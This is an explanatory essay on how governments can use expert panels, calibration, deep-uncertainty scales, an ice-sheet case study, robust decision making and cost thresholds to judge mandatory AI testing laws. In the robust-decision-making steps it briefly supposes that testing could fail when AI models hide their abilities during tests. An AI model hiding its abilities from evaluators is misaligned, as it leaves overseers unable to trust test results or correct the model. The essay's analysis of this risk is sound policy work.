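Here is an example with invented figures. There is a 30% chance that AI becomes much more dangerous over the next few years. The law has an 80% chance of passing if it does and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Either way, the law would cut the risk of serious harm by 40%.

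| | Risk without the law | Risk with the law |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes much more dangerous | 10% | 6% |
| AI does not | 1% | 0.6% |

The overall chance that the law passes is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 31%. An expert who knew all these figures would correctly give the following answers:

Risk if the law passes: (0.24 × 6% + 0.07 × 0.6%) / 0.31 = 4.8%

Risk if it doesn't: (0.06 × 10% + 0.63 × 1%) / 0.69 = 1.8%

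A careless reader would conclude that the law almost triples the risk. To find its real effect, one has to compare the same circumstances with and without it:

Risk if the government passes the law whatever happens: 0.3 × 6% + 0.7 × 0.6% = 2.2%

Risk if the government never passes it: 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 1% = 3.7%

To isolate a law's effect on risk, an organiser can ask experts to imagine that parliament is tied and a coin toss decides the vote. The experts then estimate how likely serious harm is if the law passes and how likely it is if the law fails. The coin toss is unrelated to how dangerous AI is, so any difference between the two estimates must come from the law. Alternatively, the organiser can describe the state of AI on the day of the vote and ask for both estimates under that description.

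Forecasts that depend on the pace of AI progress have the same problem as the economic forecasts. The panel's median expert thought an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely after rapid progress as after slow progress, but the pace of AI may not account for all of that difference. Worlds with slow progress might also have less rivalry between countries, for example, so a law that slowed AI down wouldn't necessarily reduce the risk fivefold.

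### How well experts predict the effects of a measure

A well-worded question is useful only if the experts can answer it. There is little direct evidence on how well experts answer questions about AI, and it is discouraging. In one trial, experts expected AI tools to save programmers time, but the tools slowed them down. Most forecasters also overestimated how well novices would do in the laboratory. Predicting how a law will affect a whole industry is probably harder.

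Other fields have a longer record. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, report on 49 panels that used Cooke's classical model. About a dozen dealt with the effects of interventions, including grants to enrol children in health insurance, surgical operations and official health warnings. Across all 49, only 133 of the 516 experts, about a quarter, passed a standard statistical test of calibration, though most panels had at least one expert who passed. On held-out questions, weighting experts by their test results beat a plain average in 42 of the 49 panels.

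Those results show that most experts are poor at stating how uncertain they are. They come from test questions with known answers rather than later checks on whether the grants or operations worked as predicted, so they don't measure how well anyone predicts what an intervention will do.

A regulator could collect better evidence by randomly choosing half of the models due for release and giving outside testers extra time with them. Before the testing began, a panel could forecast how many serious faults the testers would find, and how many faults users would later discover in each half. The results would show what the extra testing achieved and whether the experts could predict it.

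### What surveys on AI safety measures have asked

Surveys on AI policy have mostly asked experts what they favour or expect, and seldom how much harm a particular measure would prevent. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) reports how much 51 of 92 invited experts agreed with 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do. An expert might agree with a measure because it works well, because it costs little, or because even a small risk seems intolerable, and the ratings don't distinguish between these reasons.

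*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study from January and February 2025, in which 24 American experts assessed 11 kinds of legal and policy measure. The experts were unsure whether most measures were desirable or feasible, and grew more doubtful about feasibility as the study went on. The most promising measures were voluntary standards and incentives to find and disclose risks. Mandatory audits and mandatory safety standards were among the least promising. The experts also thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years.

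European experts had seemed to take nearly the opposite view a few months earlier. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 of them in mid-2024, and 80% of those who answered the question disagreed that the EU should continue to rely on industry to regulate itself. But the Americans were considering what could reduce catastrophic risk under their own political system, while the Europeans were saying what the EU ought to do, so the two panels may not disagree about how well mandatory testing works. Neither survey's headline results include an estimate of how much harm testing would prevent.

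Respondents to the European survey judged both how likely and how desirable each development was, which separated their forecasts from their wishes. Strong global institutions for governing AI by 2030 seemed desirable to 86% of them, but only 28% thought such institutions likely. Almost half wanted governments to severely restrict larger and more capable models within a few years, but 82% thought this unlikely or were neutral about its chances. Asking only whether each policy was "promising" would have hidden this gap.

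The desirability ratings depend on whom the organisers invited and who replied. Only two of the 22 people in the first round came from industry. Ojanen and colleagues suggest that the panel's make-up may explain why it ranked regulation's threat to innovation last among the emerging issues. Adding more industry experts could change the average rating even if no one had learned anything new about AI.

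The study of 272 experts on AI risks came closer to addressing effects, because it compared existing practice with "pragmatic" safeguards. But MIT describes these safeguards as any cost-effective effort by companies or governments, so the answers don't show what testing alone would do.

A more useful question would be, "Of 100 models with a specified dangerous ability, how many would the required tests detect before release, and how many would the company have detected anyway?" The organiser should also state how many staff the regulator has. In the European survey, 84% of respondents rated enforcement resources as important to keeping the EU's AI Act effective as technology changes, a higher share than for any feature of the law's design.

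### Levels of uncertainty

A regulator can measure how many faults a test detects, but not how much testing changes the chance of a catastrophe decades from now. Warren Walker, Vincent Marchau and colleagues developed a scale for distinguishing such cases, which appears in the book *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (2019). The examples in the table apply it to AI.

| Level | What analysts can say about the future | Possible AI example |
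|---|---|---|
| 1 | One future is clear enough to plan for | A released model's score when someone repeats a test |
| 2 | Several futures are possible, and analysts can give their probabilities | Next year's reported cybercrime losses |
| 3 | A few futures are plausible, but analysts can't give their probabilities | Whether companies obey a testing law, avoid it or move abroad |
| 4a | Very many futures are plausible | How a testing law affects the risk of catastrophe by 2100 |
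| 4b | Analysts know only that they don't know | Dangers nobody has thought of |

Level 4 is deep uncertainty. *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023) quotes a definition from Robert Lempert and colleagues that also covers cases where people can't agree how to value the outcomes. A panel could therefore agree on every probability and still leave a government in deep uncertainty about a testing law.

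People can also disagree about which level a question belongs to. A forecaster who thinks any belief can be stated as a probability might put the question of extinction at level 2, while Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism implies that it belongs at level 4.

Experts can still contribute at the higher levels, though not always with numbers. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* (Knol, Slottje and colleagues, 2010) describes a study of genetically modified crops in which experts identified two areas where too little was known. A panel on AI testing could do the same by listing the dangerous abilities for which no good test exists. Knol and colleagues regard elicitation as a temporary summary of limited knowledge, to use until better research is available.

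### When one probability says too little

An expert who gives a probability of 5% may have counted hundreds of cases or may be guessing. Some decision theorists think a single probability doesn't describe the state of mind of an expert who is guessing.

Suppose one bag contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer the first bag when they would win a prize for drawing red, and also when they would win it for drawing black. No single probability can explain both choices, because preferring the first bag for red implies that red has less than a 50% chance in the second bag, and preferring it for black implies that black does too. Daniel Ellsberg, who made this problem famous, called the missing information *ambiguity*.

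In *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty about climate change?*, Millner, Calel and colleagues (2013) designed a choice experiment to detect ambiguity in climate scientists' beliefs about climate sensitivity, which is how much the world eventually warms if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubles. Although scientists have studied this quantity intensively, an appreciable share of the participants made choices that no single set of probabilities could explain. The researchers expect the problem to be worse for less well-understood quantities, and conclude that ordinary elicitations may understate experts' uncertainty.

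A government would want to know how much evidence an expert's probability is based on, even if the scientists' choices were mistakes and a careful expert should settle on one number. An organiser can ask each expert for the range of probabilities they consider reasonable, and for the evidence that would move them to either end.

### The ice-sheet panel

Climate researchers have asked experts for numerical estimates under deep uncertainty, and officials have then had to decide how to use those estimates. The ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica are the largest source of uncertainty about future sea level. Computer models of the ice sheets have serious limitations, and satellites had been observing them for only about 25 years when Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues published *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019).

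The researchers questioned 22 specialists at two-day workshops near London and in Washington in early 2018. They discarded judgments from two who had misunderstood the definitions or the starting values. After 16 test questions, Cooke's method gave weight to only eight experts. A cut-off chosen only for the best score would have left two, but the researchers wanted to include experts from both workshops.

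For two levels of warming, the specialists estimated how much snow would accumulate, how much ice would melt and how much ice would slide into the sea. Bamber and colleagues combined the results with existing projections for other causes of sea-level rise, such as the expansion of water as it warms.

| Warming by 2100 | Rise from ice sheets: median | Rise from ice sheets: 5% chance of more than | Total rise: median | Total rise: 5% chance of more than |
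|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 26 cm | 81 cm | 69 cm | 126 cm |
| 5 °C | 51 cm | 178 cm | 111 cm | 238 cm |

The expert panel's upper estimate was more than twice the highest value in earlier projections by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. The two ranges aren't directly comparable, though, because the IPCC meant its range to have only about a two-thirds chance of containing the true value.

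The specialists were also more uncertain than a similar panel had been in 2012. Six years of research had revealed new ways in which ice might collapse. AI experts' estimates could spread out for the same reason, so a wider range doesn't necessarily mean that a panel has failed.

Bamber and colleagues also asked how extreme outcomes are linked. For example, they asked how likely melting in Greenland is to exceed its 95th percentile if the flow of ice from there into the sea does. If the two were independent, the answer would be 5%. Taking such links into account raised the estimates by roughly 15%. Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke (2024) reanalysed the answers with a more detailed model in *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* and again found that the links make very large rises more likely. The 272-expert study of AI risks didn't ask about such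 links, which is one reason its probabilities of catastrophe are hard to combine.

### How far planners should trust the ice-sheet numbers

Researchers disagree about how useful expert probabilities are. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* accepts that they are valuable when someone can check the experts against known data, but cautions that this is difficult for unobserved events and poorly understood processes. The 16 test questions showed which experts could judge uncertainty about known facts in glaciology, but not which could foresee the collapse of an ice sheet.

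The method of combining the answers also affects the result. *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections about Antarctic ice sheet responses* (2017) found that projections depended considerably on which mathematical curve the researchers fitted to the experts' answers, particularly for extreme outcomes, which matter most to someone building a sea wall.

In an earlier dispute over the 2012 panel, Hylke de Vries and Roderik van de Wal proposed combining the experts' answers into a "consensus" distribution. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) replied, in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*, that this amounted to averaging the experts' low, middle and high figures separately. That method failed the standard calibration test in 18 of 33 panels.

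In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC based its main projections on groups of ice-sheet models, in which it had "medium confidence". It put the 2018 panel's numbers into a wider, "low confidence" range, along with results from a single model of collapsing ice cliffs. Instead of averaging these sources, the IPCC reported a range wide enough to cover the sources' different results.

Kopp and colleagues support this approach because it shows planners both the probabilities and how far the sources disagree. Kopp and Oppenheimer had also worked on the 2018 panel, so they were defending a low-confidence label for their own results. Scientists have physical models and decades of observations of ice sheets. They have much less evidence about whether AI will cause human extinction, so estimates of that risk deserve no more confidence than the ice-sheet estimates.

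Planners can still use low-confidence numbers, depending on how serious a mistake would be. California's 2018 guidance recommended a moderately high sea-level projection for projects that could tolerate some risk and an extreme scenario for those that could tolerate very little. An occasional flood matters far less on a footpath than at a power station. *Fusion of Probabilistic Projections of Sea-Level Rise* (2024) combined several kinds of evidence and suggested its 95th percentile, 1.9 metres, as a basis for the most cautious planning. Choosing between these figures requires judging which mistakes are tolerable, and glaciologists have no special authority on that question.

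### Robust decision making

Cost-benefit analysis normally starts with probabilities, so it runs into trouble when people can't agree on them. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND developed an alternative, robust decision making, which looks for measures that do reasonably well across many possible futures. Applied to AI testing, it would work like this:

1. List the possible measures, the uncertain factors, how they affect one another and what counts as success. The uncertain factors might include how many dangerous models companies build and how often tests detect them.
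2. Use a computer model to calculate how each measure would do in thousands of combinations of those factors, without yet saying how likely any combination is.
3. Look for what the bad results have in common. Mandatory testing might fail mainly when models hide their abilities during tests.
4. Show decision-makers the trade-offs, and only then ask whether the conditions that cause failure are likely enough to matter.
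5. Change the measures to deal with those failures, and repeat the analysis.

*Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections* applies the method to flood protection at the Port of Los Angeles. It first identifies the conditions in which strengthening the port at its next upgrade would be worth the money, then examines whether the evidence makes those conditions likely enough to justify the work. People who disagree about the probability of a severe flood can still work together on the first step.

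### Finding the threshold

A simple calculation can do part of the same job. Suppose that an AI catastrophe would cost 100 units, and that mandatory testing costs 2 units and would reduce that loss to 20. If the probability of catastrophe is *p*, testing saves an average of 80*p*. It is worth its cost if 80*p* is more than 2, which means that *p* must be above 2.5%. In general:

threshold = cost of the measure / reduction in the loss

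The concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration ended with a median estimate of 20%, and the sceptics with 0.12%. These estimates are on opposite sides of the threshold, so the two groups would disagree about the law. If a simpler test cost only 0.08 units and reduced the loss by as much as the law does, the threshold would fall to 0.1%, and both groups should support the test.

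| | Average saving | Worth a cost of 2? | Worth a cost of 0.08? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of 20% | 16 | Yes | Yes |
| Risk of 0.12% | 0.096 | No | Yes, narrowly |

With cheaper measures, the groups could act without first settling their disagreement about the risk. Looking for such measures is therefore more useful than trying again to agree on a probability.

The size of the loss is partly a value judgment. Someone who cares greatly about future generations might put the loss from the catastrophe at 2,500 units, and say that testing would reduce it to 500. Even if the test cost 2 units, the threshold would then be 0.1%, so they would support the expensive test even if they accepted the sceptics' estimate of the risk. Others may object to the calculation because it leaves out their belief that a government needs strong evidence before it restricts people's freedom. More research on AI won't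 resolve either disagreement.

### Comparing regrets

When no cheap measure is available, a government can compare how badly each option could turn out. An option's *regret* is its average cost minus that of the best option at the same level of risk. Suppose the government has another option, testing only the most capable models, which costs 0.5 units and reduces the loss from 100 to 40. The table gives each option's cost plus its average remaining loss.

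| Option | Total if the risk is 0.12% | Total if the risk is 20% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No testing | 0.12 | 20 | 14 |
| Test only the most capable models | 0.55 | 8.5 | 2.5 |
| Test all models | 2.02 | 6 | 1.9 |

Testing all models has the smallest maximum regret, so a cautious government might choose it without deciding which group is right. But this result depends on the 20% estimate. If the highest estimate were 5%, the maximum regret would be about 0.4 for limited testing and still 1.9 for testing all models, so limited testing would be the better choice.

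Robust methods therefore don't completely avoid the dispute about probabilities. Someone has to decide which futures are plausible enough to include, and one extreme estimate can change the recommendation. The analyst should report the top estimate at which the preferred option changes, which is about 17% in this example.

### What to ask a panel

Experts who disagree about the risk of catastrophe may still be able to estimate the other numbers in these calculations. For mandatory testing, these include the cost of the tests, the length of the delays, the share of dangerous models that tests would detect and the share of harm that comes from models the law covers.

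Suppose a panel estimates that tests would detect 70% of dangerous models, that regulators would block every model detected, and that 60% of the harm would come from models the law covers. Testing would then prevent 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, of the loss, not the 80% assumed earlier. The threshold for the cheap test, which costs 0.08 units, would rise from 0.1% to 0.19%, so the sceptics would no longer support it. The concerned group would support even the expensive test, whose threshold would be 4.8%. Whether the groups can agree therefore depends partly on how well the tests work. Researchers can partly measure this by planting dangerous abilities in models and seeing whether testers find them.

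A panel can also suggest warning signs. Kopp and colleagues describe *adaptation pathways*, in which planners start with measures they are unlikely to regret and decide in advance what to do as conditions approach certain thresholds. A government could begin with disclosure programmes and legal protection for researchers who look for dangerous faults, two options that Romanosky and colleagues think could help in the near term. It could then require testing if a specified warning sign appears. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked experts which thresholds should trigger extra risk assessment or safeguards.

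A useful sign should be able to change the decision. In the earlier Bayesian example, each independent finding of dangerous abilities tripled a person's estimated odds of catastrophe. Three such findings would raise a sceptic's estimate from 0.12% to above the original testing threshold of 2.5%. If evaluators found no such abilities, the concerned forecaster's estimate of 3.4% would still be above that threshold. The organiser should ask each expert how much a proposed sign would change their estimate, then check whether the new estimate would change what they support.

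The sign also has to appear early enough. If it is likely to come a year before serious harm, and a testing law takes three years to pass and enforce, the government will be two years late. A panel can estimate both periods, using past laws to judge how long legislation takes. If the warning is likely to be too short, parliament could pass the law in advance and have the testing requirement start automatically when the sign appears.
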